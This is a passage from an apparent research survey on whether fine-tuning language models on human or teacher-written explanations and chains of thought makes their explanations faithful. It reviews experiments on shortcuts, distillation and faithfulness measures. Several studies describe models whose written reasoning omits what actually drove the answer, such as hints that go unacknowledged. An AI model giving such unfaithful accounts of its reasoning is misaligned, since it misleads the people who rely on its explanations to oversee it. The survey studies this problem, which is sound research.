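Zaman and Srivastava conclude that measures with continuous scores are more diagnostic than pass-or-fail ones. On fact-checking with Qwen, the diagnosticity of a test that replaces the reasoning with dots rose from 0.008 to 0.824 when they measured the change in the answer's probability instead of whether the answer changed. Part of that gain comes from breaking ties, which would raise even a random continuous score from near 0 to about 0.5. On the multi-step questions, the same change raised the test's diagnosticity from 0.050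 to 0.515, which is no better than chance. The result is still a reason to prefer continuous measures such as the correlational test, though they did not test that one.

More recent work gives further reason not to rely on one measure. Sun argues that no single evaluation metric is enough for every task and application. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models whose order of faithfulness was known from an external criterion. The difference between the models was statistically significant on every measure, but only some measures ranked them in the expected order, and one reversed it.

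## Does training on human explanations make models answer for the right reasons?

Training on human explanations could make a model's explanations faithful by changing how the model chooses its answers, even if it learns nothing about its own computation. Suppose that learning to write "A man cannot play a guitar while he sleeps" also leads the model to compare the two input sentences when it chooses a label. The explanation would then be faithful because the model would have adopted the annotators' reasons. Researchers can look for this change without reading the explanations, by testing the model on examples where a shortcut points to the wrong answer. A model that answers for the right reasons should still get them right.

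### What the hypothesis-only experiment shows

The earliest evidence comes from Camburu and colleagues, whose hypothesis-only networks got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations.

Part of the difference is unrelated to shortcuts. Guessing gets about a third of the labels right but almost never produces a correct explanation. The networks of 2018 also explained badly when they had the whole input. One that read both sentences and wrote only explanations scored 49.8. Removing the premise therefore lowered the explanation score by about 43 points and label accuracy by about 18.

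The experiment shows that explanations are hard to guess from the hypothesis alone. It doesn't show that a model that explains well avoids shortcuts, because the model could still choose its label from the hypothesis alone and use the premise only to write the explanation.

Other results from the same study suggest that the labels and the explanations were only loosely connected. Training on explanations did not change accuracy on SNLI, and it barely raised accuracy on two inference datasets that the model had not trained on, from 53.27% to 53.54% on SICK-E and from 57.00% to 57.16% on MultiNLI, which covers many genres of speech and writing. The researchers also checked explanations for items that the model had labeled correctly. On SICK-E, 30.64% of these explanations were correct, compared with only 1.92% on MultiNLI, where most were nonsense or off topic. If the model had chosen its MultiNLI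 labels for the reasons a person would give, we might expect it to state those reasons more often. But the part of the network that wrote the explanations may have failed on unfamiliar text.

### How Ross and colleagues tested for shortcuts

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this directly. They fine-tuned two sizes each of T5, GPT-2 and BART, a Facebook model similar in design to T5. The six models had 140 to 774 million parameters. For each one, they compared a version trained only on labels with a version that also learned to write an explanation after the label. They trained on 1,000 to 100,000 examples from e-SNLI and 1,000 to 7,598 from ECQA. Because results varied between training runs, they repeated each setting 5 or 10 times, training more than 700 models in all.

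Two of their tests came from datasets that other researchers had built to expose shortcuts. HANS contains sentence pairs made from templates, in which superficial similarities can suggest the wrong label. For example, the premise might say that a lawyer thanked a judge, and the hypothesis that the judge thanked the lawyer, which uses the same words but doesn't follow. For CAD, people edited existing items so that the correct label changed.

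Ross and colleagues also picked out hard items from the original test sets. They first looked for words that occur unusually often with one label in the training data. Suppose a word appears in n items and a share p of them are contradictions. With three equally common labels, the standard statistic for this comparison is

z = (p − 1/3) / √[(1/3)(2/3) / n].

They treated any word with a z above 2 as a possible shortcut. "Sleeping" had a z of 80.68 for contradiction. They also included one non-word feature, an overlap of at least 80% between the words of the hypothesis and the premise. It had the highest z, 140.16 for entailment.

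The researchers counted an item as hard if it contained features associated with a wrong label and none associated with the correct one. Easy items were the reverse, and the researchers left out items with both kinds of feature. A model that relies on these features should do much better on the easy items, so a smaller gap between the two groups suggests less reliance on shortcuts. For ECQA, the features were words unusually common in correct answer choices, such as "fountain", so a question with "fountain" in a wrong choice could count as hard.

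The threshold of 2 is low. A word that appears in 200 items reaches it if 80 of them are contradictions, when chance would give about 67. SNLI had 3,496 such features, and many of them may be weak clues that no model relies on. The subsets are also small, with 333 hard and 76 easy items for SNLI, so a change of 2 points on the hard items is only about seven answers. It therefore helps that Ross and colleagues also used the items that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

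### Explanations helped when data were scarce

On natural language inference, learning to explain made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust when they had few training examples. With more examples, the effect tended to reverse. Every model except the larger BART did worse than its counterpart trained only on labels on at least some of the tests built from SNLI. Both T5 models did worse on HANS at every training set size, although the larger one had a smaller gap between easy and hard items when trained on at least 5,000 examples.

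The results for ECQA were less consistent. The larger BART and GPT-2 models generally benefited, while the smaller ones and both T5 models tended to get worse with the full 7,598 examples. Most improvements on hard questions were no bigger than their standard errors. Only 43 words in ECQA passed the threshold, so the explanations had fewer shortcuts to correct.

The larger BART model with 1,000 SNLI examples is one of the favorable cases. The table shows its accuracy without explanations and the change when it also learned to write them, with standard errors. In the last column, the researchers had shuffled the explanations so that they no longer belonged to their items:

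| Test | Labels only | With explanations | With shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test set | 84.62 | +1.05 ± 0.21 | −0.59 ± 0.37 |
| CAD | 71.20 | +1.75 ± 0.34 | −2.11 ± 0.45 |
| HANS | 50.18 | +0.44 ± 0.19 | +0.86 ± 0.52 |
| Items the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong | 73.68 | +1.56 ± 0.40 | −1.81 ± 0.50 |
| Hard items | 73.82 | +2.04 ± 0.91 | −2.51 ± 1.60 |
| Gap between easy and hard items | 14.70 | −2.04 ± 1.93 | +4.15 ± 2.85 |

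The content of the explanations evidently mattered, because shuffled explanations made the model worse on every test except HANS. But the improvements were small. The gap between easy and hard items shrank from 14.70 to about 12.7 points, a change barely larger than its standard error, so most of the model's apparent reliance on shortcuts remained. On HANS, the model stayed near 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between two labels.

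Within each family, the larger model usually gained more from explanations or lost less. The harmful effects may therefore not carry over to current models, which are far larger, but the study compared only two sizes per family.

Ross and colleagues do not establish why more data reversed the effect. Explanations may add useful information when labels are scarce, but take up network capacity needed to learn from the labels when they are plentiful. That would also fit the better results of the larger models. The researchers warn that training a model to explain itself can make it rely more on spurious correlations and so become less trustworthy.

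### An explanation may not separate the reason from the shortcut

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, noted that several studies, including those by Camburu et al. and Narang et al., found that training models to write explanations did not improve their accuracy. They called it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without any effect on how well it does the task.

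One study used an artificial task in which the researchers knew the correct reason for every label. Each input was a list of 20 numbers, and the first two determined which others to count. In one example, the list began with 962 and 1. The 962 stood for two pairs, (80, 40) and (17, 27), and the 1 selected the first pair. The correct label was 1 because the list contained more 80s than 40s. The explanation listed both pairs.

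The model in this study searched for explanations of similar training items and read them along with the input, whereas a self-rationalizing model writes its own explanations. With 5,000 training items, adding explanations raised accuracy from about 62% to more than 98%. Without explanations, accuracy reached only 87.11% even with 50,000 items.

Hase and Bansal then introduced a spurious correlation. In the training data, the pair that didn't matter always agreed with the pair that did, so a model could get the right label from either one. In the test data, the two agreed only half the time. The model's accuracy was only about 75%, even when the researchers gave it the right explanation. A model that answered 1 whenever either pair favored it would get this score. Giving the model only the pair that mattered didn't solve the problem. Accuracy passed 99% only when the two pairs were unrelated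 in the training data and the explanation listed both.

A person would take an explanation that names the right pair as an instruction to ignore the other one. In the model's training examples, following that instruction always gave the same label as ignoring it, so the model couldn't learn what the explanation meant. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations help a model choose a real reason over a shortcut only if it can already interpret them. A language model trained on a lot of English text may have an advantage here over a model trained on lists of numbers. Still, the sentence about the guitar doesn't state that "sleeping" is an unreliable clue, so a model must learn that from items in which the word appears and the label is not contradiction.

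The method did not significantly improve results on real data. On the full e-SNLI dataset, accuracy was 91.06% without retrieved explanations and 91.41% with them. Hase and Bansal list six conditions that such a method has to meet. For example, an explanation must supply something the model could not easily infer from the input and be relevant to items other than the one it was written for. They suspect that e-SNLI fails at least one of the six, but they could not determine which.

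### Does the quality of the explanations matter?

The noisy explanations in CoS-E might be a poor source of reasons, and the more careful ones in ECQA a better source. Sun and colleagues compared the two by training T5 models with 220 million parameters to read a question together with its human explanation and choose the answer. The table gives accuracy with and without an explanation at test time. The researchers shuffled the sentences in the ECQA explanations so that their order did not reveal the answer:

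| Training items with an explanation | No explanation at test time | Human explanation at test time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.00 | 46.11 (CoS-E), 54.95 (ECQA) |
| 5%, from CoS-E | 53.78 | 72.53 |
| All, from CoS-E | 48.24 | 78.46 |
| 5%, from ECQA | 54.05 | 86.35 |
| All, from ECQA | 38.08 | 96.56 |

The ECQA explanations helped more, but only when the model could read one at test time. Without one, every model trained on explanations did worse than the model trained without them. The models had learned to use explanations, but apparently not to answer questions better when they had none to read.

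Much of the benefit also came from explanations that give away the answer. To exclude these, Sun and colleagues looked at 59 CoS-E explanations that add background knowledge without revealing the answer. Training with 5% of the explanations raised accuracy on these items from 40.68% to 59.89%, which the paper reports as a 47% relative improvement. But the 40.68% comes from a model that was trained without explanations and then given them. Unfamiliar explanations made this model worse (first row of the table), so part of the gain may come from getting used to the format.

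Explanations written by T5 were much less useful. Models trained on them and given them at test time answered about 36% to 47% of the questions correctly, compared with 57% for the model without explanations. *REV* (2022), which measures how much new information an explanation adds, likewise found that a model trained on CoS-E wrote explanations that supported the answer but added little else.

The ECQA experiments of Ross and colleagues are more relevant to self-rationalizing models, which have to write the explanation themselves. They trained the larger BART model on 1,000 questions with different parts of the ECQA explanations. Reasons for the correct choice raised accuracy on hard questions by 2.2 points. Reasons against the wrong choices, which may help a person understand a question, lowered it by 3.7 points, and combining the two kinds lowered it by 1.7. The last two types of explanation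 are about twice as long as the first, but accuracy still fell when the researchers cut them to the first type's maximum length.

### Results from larger and newer models

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, reached a more favorable conclusion than Ross and colleagues. They planted spurious cues in the training data and found that models trained with explanations were less affected by them. The type of cue may explain some of the disagreement. A planted cue can be unrelated to the meaning of the text, so human explanations don't direct the model's attention to it. The word "sleeping" is harder to unlearn because it is often part of a genuine reason for answering "contradiction".

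Training on explanations can improve a model's performance even when the explanations contain no reasons. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to rate the quality of conversations and write explanations, using examples written by other language models. Learning to write the explanations lowered the error in every comparison on the datasets used for training. The researchers then replaced each explanation with random words drawn from the whole set of explanations, with common words appearing more often. For ratings of how natural a conversation sounds, training on the random words gave about a third of the average improvement from the original explanations.

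Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra text works as regularization, keeping the model from fitting the training labels too closely. Ross and colleagues' shuffled explanations mostly had the opposite effect, perhaps because a coherent argument about the wrong item misleads a model more than a random string of words. Most studies that report a benefit from explanations include neither control.

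The broadest test on unfamiliar data is *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, by Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned a large version of T5 and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, either on e-SNLI or on a fact-checking dataset whose explanations were written by GPT-3. They tested the models on 19 other datasets for inference, fact-checking and finding errors in summaries.

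The model that predicted labels best was an OLMo trained on 128 fact-checking examples per label. Its average F1 score was 63.2, and it scored 65.9 on HANS, which tests whether a model relies on shortcuts. The same model trained on e-SNLI averaged 55.7 and scored 51.7 on HANS. The choice of training data therefore made a large difference on HANS, but the study doesn't show whether the explanations contributed, because it did not include models trained on labels alone.

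The explanation scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Crowd workers saw an item with its correct label and judged whether the explanation justified that label. They rated only items that the model had answered correctly. For the full datasets, Yang and colleagues used an automatic score from a T5 model trained to predict such judgments. This score had a correlation of 0.484 with the workers' ratings.

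They report that models with higher label accuracy also tend to write better explanations. Some of this relationship is built into the automatic score, which always measures whether the explanation supports the correct label. When a model answers wrongly and argues for its own answer, the explanation gets a low score even if it accurately reports the model's mistake. The relationship is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that good reasons and good explanations develop together.

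### Right reasons and faithful reports

Tests for shortcuts examine only the labels. They can show that a model has better reasons for its answers, but not that its explanations describe those reasons. In the example of the man with the guitar, there are four possibilities:

| | The explanation mentions the guitar | The explanation mentions only the word "sleeping" |
|---|---|---|
| The model compares the sentences | Good reason, faithful report | Good reason, unfaithful report |
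| The model reacts to "sleeping" | Bad reason, unfaithful report | Bad reason, faithful report |

Training on human explanations encourages a model to cite the reasons annotators gave, but it makes the model answer for those reasons only if it also changes how the model chooses its label. In the experiments of Ross and colleagues, it moved labels toward the right reasons slightly at best, and with more data it often moved them away. The explanations would have cited the annotators' reasons in either case.

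A model that relies on the word "sleeping" and cites it in its explanations would do as badly on the hard items as one whose explanations omit it, but the first model's developers would know which shortcut to remove.

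## What happens when large language models are fine-tuned on written reasoning?

Most self-rationalizing models of 2018 to 2022 learned to write explanations of a sentence or two by imitating ones that people had written. Models now often reason in several steps before they answer, and the reasoning they imitate increasingly comes from a stronger model. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this kind of training, traces the shift to model-written reasoning to models with more than 100 billion parameters, which can write useful reasoning after seeing only a few examples.

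The most common training text is now a chain of reasoning c followed by an answer y. For an input x, the loss is

L = −log p(c | x) − log p(y | x, c).

The earlier argument about the loss still applies, because the first term only rewards matching text that someone else wrote. A reasoning chain can be hundreds of tokens long, so imitation makes up even more of the loss than it did with one-sentence explanations.

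### A long chain can do computation that the answer needs

Some problems take more steps than a model can carry out before writing its first word, so it can solve them only by using the text it writes. Another earlier argument, that a model's explanation may play no part in its answer, therefore no longer holds in general. It still applies to SNLI, where a model can usually label a pair of sentences without writing anything first.

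Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, measured how much a model relies on its written reasoning with a puzzle. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D, and the model has to track them through a series of swaps, writing down all four positions after each one. Xin replaced one line of the model's solution with a wrong arrangement and let the model continue. For example, the boxes might hold B, A, C, D after the first swap, and Xin might change that line to D, A, C, B. If the next swap exchanges the last two boxes, a model that relies on the written line will continue with D, A, B, C. A model that keeps track of the letters internally could still write the correct arrangement, B, A, D, C.

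The Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters followed the altered line in 97% to nearly 100% of cases, compared with 16% to 18% for those with 0.6 billion. Much of this difference comes from ability at the puzzle, because a model that cannot track the letters also cannot work out what follows from the altered line. Without written steps, even the models that were good at the puzzle scored only about 4% on problems with four or more swaps, the same as guessing among the 24 possible arrangements.

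In such cases the written steps are part of the computation, so the model cannot have made them up to justify an answer it already had. But Xin chose the puzzle for this property, which depends on the model as well as the problem. When the puzzle had only two swaps, one of the 14-billion-parameter models got 58% right without writing any steps.

The larger models did not learn this reliance from later training on instructions and reasoning. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters followed the altered line about equally often with and without such training. The rates differed by at most 2.3 percentage points on problems where the models' own steps had been correct.

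### Who writes the reasoning

Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. It is much cheaper than paying people to write explanations, but it changes what the training text describes.

The crowd workers who wrote the explanations in e-SNLI and CoS-E had not chosen the answers they explained. A teacher model may choose its own answer, and its written reasoning may have helped produce that answer. The reasoning could therefore describe the teacher's computation faithfully, but that doesn't mean it describes the student's. If a teacher's answer depends on the word "sleeping" but its explanation is about the guitar, the student can learn both to rely on that word and to write about the guitar.

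In other studies, the teacher is given the correct answer first and has to justify it, much as the crowd workers did. When the teacher isn't given the answer, researchers often discard any chain of reasoning that ends in a wrong one. This removes some bad reasoning but keeps chains that reach the right answer for a bad reason. Chen and colleagues also warn in their survey that model-written text passes on the teacher's biases.

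Few studies train the same model on human-written and model-written text for the same questions. Differences between older and newer results could therefore come from who wrote the text, its length, its accuracy or the size of the model being trained.

### Explanations beside the answer or before it

In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) trained T5 models on explanations written by PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. People wrote only the ten or so examples in PaLM's prompt. As in the MT-RE design of Hase and colleagues, the T5 models answer and explain in separate outputs, and the loss is a weighted sum of the two parts. A main reason for separating the outputs was that a user who wants only the answer doesn't have to wait for an explanation.

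The more common alternative is to train the student to write the explanation and then the answer as one text. Hsieh and colleagues compared the two using T5 with 220 million parameters. ANLI is a harder dataset for natural language inference, and SVAMP contains arithmetic problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
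| Answers only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| Explanation, then answer | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Separate outputs | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

Hsieh and colleagues got the best accuracy on all four datasets when the student model produced labels and explanations as separate outputs. A student trained this way on 12.5% of e-SNLI did better than one trained on all of its labels without explanations. These results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the explanations were faithful. When Hase and colleagues tested this design, its explanations helped an observer least.

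Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, looked into why such explanations help. Their teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, saw each question with its correct answer and wrote an explanation. They trained three small students with the explanation either before or after the answer, and then repeated this with the words of each explanation in random order. The table gives accuracy on CommonsenseQA, where guessing would give 20%:

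| Training text | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.11 | 67.77 | 68.53 |
| Explanation, then answer | 67.20 | 70.83 | 70.61 |
| Answer, then explanation | 70.92 | 72.56 | 72.64 |
| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 34.56 | 19.37 | 25.80 |
| Answer, then shuffled explanation | 69.56 | 72.19 | 71.13 |

The student models did best when the explanation came after the answer, where it could not help them work out the answer. Jumbling the explanation's words hardly affected the results. Wadhwa and colleagues could even replace the explanation with a few key words, chosen by measuring how much each word influenced a model's answer. On the QuaRel dataset, key words chosen by people also helped, but less. The student models seem to have learned which words connect a question with its answer, which doesn't require following an argument.

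Accuracy fell sharply when students were trained to write a shuffled explanation before the answer. On QuaRel, where questions have only two choices, they scored between 21% and 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so they must often have failed to give a valid answer. The drop may therefore mainly show that students trained to write incoherent text have trouble stopping, rather than that they relied on coherent reasoning when it came first.

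These experiments used student models with at most about 2 billion parameters, and most of the questions needed little reasoning. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, researchers have tested the answer-first and separate-output designs only on models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, while explanation-first training is standard for large models and hard problems. Chen and colleagues also report that the reasoning and answer contradict each other more often when the model produces them separately.

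### Fine-tuning without reasoning text

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether fine-tuning makes a model's reasoning less faithful. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions (MedQA), questions about everyday situations (CosmosQA) or school mathematics (GSM8K). The training data for MedQA and CosmosQA contained only questions and answers. For GSM8K, they also included the dataset's human-written worked solutions, because training on answers alone did not improve accuracy.

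After fine-tuning, the models reasoned step by step before answering, and the researchers altered this reasoning in three ways:

- Early stopping: they cut the reasoning off after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and asked for the answer.
- Filler: they replaced the remaining steps with dots.
- Paraphrase: they had another model reword some of the steps without changing their meaning.

If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is cut short or replaced with filler, the missing steps probably did not influence it, and the researchers count this against faithfulness. In the paraphrase test, a changed answer counts against faithfulness because it suggests that the model relied on particular words rather than the logic.

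The Llama models trained on MedQA or CosmosQA did worse than the original model. Their answers stayed the same more often when the researchers cut the reasoning short or replaced it with filler, and changed more often on average when they paraphrased it. Fine-tuning made little difference to GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Lobo and colleagues suggest that larger models need smaller changes to their weights to learn a new task. But GPT-4 also had less room to get worse, because its answers already tended to stay the same when steps were removed or replaced.

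One example suggests what went wrong with Llama. Asked about a man with a painful eye, the original model discussed his contact lenses, job and asthma, while a fine-tuned version wrote almost the same sentence about pain and blurry vision eight times. Cutting off the last six would hardly affect the answer. Fine-tuning had trained the model to answer without reasoning, and it seems to have lost some of its ability to reason in writing.

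These results are weak evidence about imitating explanations, because most of the models were fine-tuned on data without explanations. The Llama model trained on GSM8K, which includes human-written solutions, was more likely to reason faithfully than the other two. This might be because of the solutions, or because mathematics depends more on written steps.

### Fine-tuning on a model's own reasoning

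Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained each model on reasoning that the model itself had written. They scored each chain of reasoning for faithfulness and, in some versions, kept only the highest-scoring ones.

Their measure resembles early stopping but uses probabilities. They give the model the first k steps and record the probability pₖ of the answer it reached after the full chain. The score is the area above the curve of these probabilities, or roughly

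faithfulness ≈ 1 − average of pₖ.

It is close to 0 if the model is sure of its answer before it reasons, and higher if the answer becomes likely only toward the end. The table gives accuracy and then faithfulness for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on algebra problems (AQuA), logic puzzles (LogiQA) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA):

| Training | AQuA | LogiQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
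| None | 0.43 / 0.61 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.56 / 0.23 |
| Answers only | 0.43 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.23 |
| Its most faithful reasoning | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.55 / 0.31 |

On TruthfulQA, training on the most faithful reasoning raised Llama's faithfulness score from 0.23 to 0.31. Ley and colleagues report that accuracy fell by about 20%, but this appears to compare the model's accuracy of 0.55 with the 0.75 of a model trained on answers only. Llama scored 0.56 before fine-tuning, so training on reasoning left its accuracy almost unchanged, while training on answers improved it.

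GPT-3.5 did not show the same conflict. Training on TruthfulQA answers gave it an accuracy of 0.83 and a faithfulness score of 0.35. The versions trained on reasoning had accuracies of 0.61 to 0.67 and no clear advantage in faithfulness. On LogiQA, however, training on reasoning raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.40 to as much as 0.51.

The strangest result is Llama's on LogiQA, where training on answers alone raised its faithfulness score from 0.41 to 0.65, far more than training on faithful reasoning did. Lobo and colleagues had found that training the same model on answers alone made its reasoning less faithful, but the two studies used different tasks and measures. A model that becomes less certain partway through its reasoning will score higher under the formula above, even if it describes its reasoning no better. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language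 Models* (2025) also suggests that studies of faithfulness may contradict each other because they use different models and evaluation methods.

The measure also assumes that reasoning is faithful only if it influences the answer. GPT-4, which Ley and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, scored only 0.04 on TruthfulQA because it could answer most questions without reasoning. Its written reasoning might still have accurately described how it knew the answers.

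### Students that rely on their reasoning

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of models on questions about common sense, law-school logic and science. The first kind was trained on long reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. The second was trained to follow instructions, and the third was trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of imitation.

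The researchers asked each model for an answer before and after it reasoned. Models distilled from R1 changed their answers in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained by reinforcement learning. Imitating R1's reasoning might have taught the distilled models to use reasoning when they answer, but they were also less certain of their initial answers. The instruction-tuned models often reached the same final accuracy with fewer changes. Because the comparison is between different models, it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the training text.

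A model can rely on its written reasoning even when that reasoning is unfaithful. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added hints to some questions, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X", with X chosen at random. They then examined cases where the hint changed the answer but the reasoning never acknowledged using it. In two of the smaller R1 students, the probability of the suggested answer often rose as the reasoning went on. The written steps led the model to X without revealing that the hint was the reason. In the 2018 pipelines, too, an explanation can cause the answer without showing what led to the explanation.

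*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) compares a 3-billion-parameter Llama model before and after distillation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher, which was itself distilled from R1. The student and teacher each read 128 of the teacher's reasoning chains, and the researchers measured how much attention each sentence received. After training, the student's attention agreed more closely with the teacher's. The student may have partly learned to use the text as the teacher does, though attention is uncertain evidence of what a model relies on.

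### Better answers with less accurate reasoning

A student model can also learn the style of its teacher model's reasoning without the knowledge behind it. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on reasoning that a DeepSeek model had written for medical exam questions. When they took the most common of 64 sampled answers to each question, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4%. But the share of reasoning steps with a factual error also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher.

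Another language model judged the steps, so the exact rates are uncertain. But a clinical expert who did not know which model had written each step found the same pattern in a sample of 150. The expert measured error rates of 27.4% for the student before training, 40.7% after training and 2.4% for the teacher. The error rate also rose, from 22.1% to 37.5%, on questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training.

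Much of the improvement in accuracy came from questions where the correct choice was the student's second most common answer before training. Training apparently changed how often the student gave answers it already gave, which could happen without better medical reasoning.

Two larger Qwen3 students showed smaller increases in errors. Mistral-7B, which started out much weaker, made fewer errors after training. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest when a student is good enough to sound like an expert and a short answer leaves most of the reasoning unchecked.

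The study measures whether the steps are true, not whether they are faithful. But if half the steps contain errors and the answers still improve, some answers probably don't depend on the steps as written.

### Visual persuasion

Training on reasoning can improve some parts of faithfulness while making others worse. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, gave models an image and a message, such as "Make coffee at home", and asked whether the image was persuasive. People had rated the images to provide the correct labels, but four large teacher models wrote the explanations. The teachers saw each image with its label and explained it from several perspectives. Some prompts asked for evidence on both sides, and some asked about the whole scene or its details.

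Four students with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters learned to write such explanations before their answers. The researchers tested the result in three ways:

- Grounding: are the explanation's claims about the image true?
- Consistency: does the explanation support the answer?
- Sensitivity: does the model become less sure of its answer when the evidence in its explanation changes?

To test sensitivity, they used an image-editing model to weaken the evidence that the explanation had cited. If I is the original image, I′ the edited one, m the message and ŷ the model's answer, they calculated

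Δ = log P(ŷ | I, m) − log P(ŷ | I′, m)

and counted the explanation as sensitive if Δ was above 0.

Training on explanations raised average grounding from 61.5% to 79.3% and consistency by about 9 percentage points. But the untrained models, which were only prompted to explain their answers, had higher sensitivity than both the models trained on explanations and those trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers.

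The gains in grounding and consistency come from the training text. The teachers wrote explanations for known labels, so the explanations nearly always supported the labels, and the students learned to make their own explanations and labels agree. The teachers also described many details of the images, so the students practiced describing what the images showed.

Lee and colleagues suggest that these same details may have lowered sensitivity. For example, a student might judge an anti-smoking poster only by whether it shows a damaged lung, but have learned to mention the lighting, the colors and the slogan as well. The student's explanation may be true and may support its answer, but editing those three extra details would not change the answer. Of the three tests, only sensitivity measures what the decision depends on, so it comes closest to testing faithfulness.

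A shift in the models' answers may also explain part of the drop in sensitivity. Precision and recall suggest that the untrained models called roughly 70% to 93% of the images persuasive, while the trained ones did so for about half. Most edits for the untrained models therefore made an image less persuasive. The trained models needed many more edits that made an image more persuasive, which may be harder to do. LLaVA, the student whose answers shifted most, also had the most notable drop in sensitivity.

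## Can a different training target make explanations faithful?

If models give unfaithful explanations because they learn to imitate human reasons, a different training target should help. Some researchers have trained models so that the answer depends on the explanation, while others have trained them so that the explanation mentions whatever the answer depended on. Both approaches have raised scores, sometimes greatly, on tests that resemble the training. The gains have mostly been smaller on other tests, and the trained explanations misled the best observers when models behaved unusually in real conversations.

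### Making the answer depend on the explanation

A model that reads an explanation before it answers can still ignore it. NILE's designers discouraged this by adding explanations borrowed from other items to the training data. Later methods alter the explanation and train the model to change its answer to match. Suppose x is the input, e is an explanation that supports the answer y, and e′ is an altered explanation that supports a different answer y′. In its simplest form, the loss is

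L = −log p(y | x, e) − log p(y′ | x, e′).

For the guitar pair, e could be "A man cannot play a guitar while he sleeps", with the label contradiction. The altered explanation e′ could be "A man on a stage may or may not be asleep", with the label neutral. Because the premise and hypothesis are the same in both cases, a model can get both labels right only by using the explanation. A model that predicts contradiction whenever "sleeping" appears gets the altered case wrong.

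*PINTO* (2022) describes a pipeline that needs no human explanations for training. A medium-sized language model writes an explanation in response to a prompt, and a second model reads it and answers. The second model is trained with counterfactual regularization, an extra loss term that discourages the model from staying confident when the researchers alter the explanation. The pipeline was more accurate than the baselines on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets and scored higher for faithfulness.

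Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, used altered explanations in distillation:

1. The teacher writes an explanation for the correct answer. According to *Survey on Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024), the method steers the teacher toward words that fit this answer closely.
2. The student learns to write the explanation and then the answer.
3. The student also trains on explanations that support a different answer, and must then give that answer.

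The student was about as accurate as the baselines, and its explanations were more faithful. However, the teacher generated its explanations to justify an answer it already had.

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) tested whether 12 large language models use the reasoning they write. They used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, and found that the models did not do so reliably. They then built FRODO, which divides the work between two small models. According to *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, one model learns to prefer valid reasoning to deliberately wrong or irrelevant reasoning, and the other learns to answer, with a loss that makes its answer depend on the reasoning it reads. FRODO did better than four baselines, including on unfamiliar data, and its explanations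 were more faithful to its answers than those from ordinary fine-tuning.

These results fit the diagnosis, since models trained by ordinary imitation did not come to rely on their explanations, but models trained with a loss that required this did. However, testing whether the answer follows the explanation measures something close to what the training rewards. Greater accuracy on unfamiliar data is more independent evidence, though it doesn't measure faithfulness.

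None of these methods controls why the explaining model wrote its explanation. As in a strict pipeline, that model could still predict contradiction from the word "sleeping" and then write about the guitar. FRODO may even make this more likely, because its explaining model is trained to favor good reasoning whether or not it used that reasoning itself.

### Correct claims beside unrelated explanations

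Another way to constrain an explanation is to tie it to facts that a computer can check. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) did this with programmatic verifiers, such as a theorem prover or a program that plays Go. Their models write an explanation followed by a short claim, for example about how long a piece of code takes to run. A small added classifier has to predict the verifier's result from the model's activations at the explanation. The loss is

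L = L_text + λ₁ · L_claim + λ₂ · L_consistency,

where L_text is the usual loss for imitating text, L_claim applies to the short claim and L_consistency is the classifier's loss.

In an artificial task, the extra loss helped the classifier and also made the claim depend more on the activations at the explanation, which the training had not directly rewarded. When the researchers replaced these activations with those from another item, the claim changed accordingly in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% without the extra loss.

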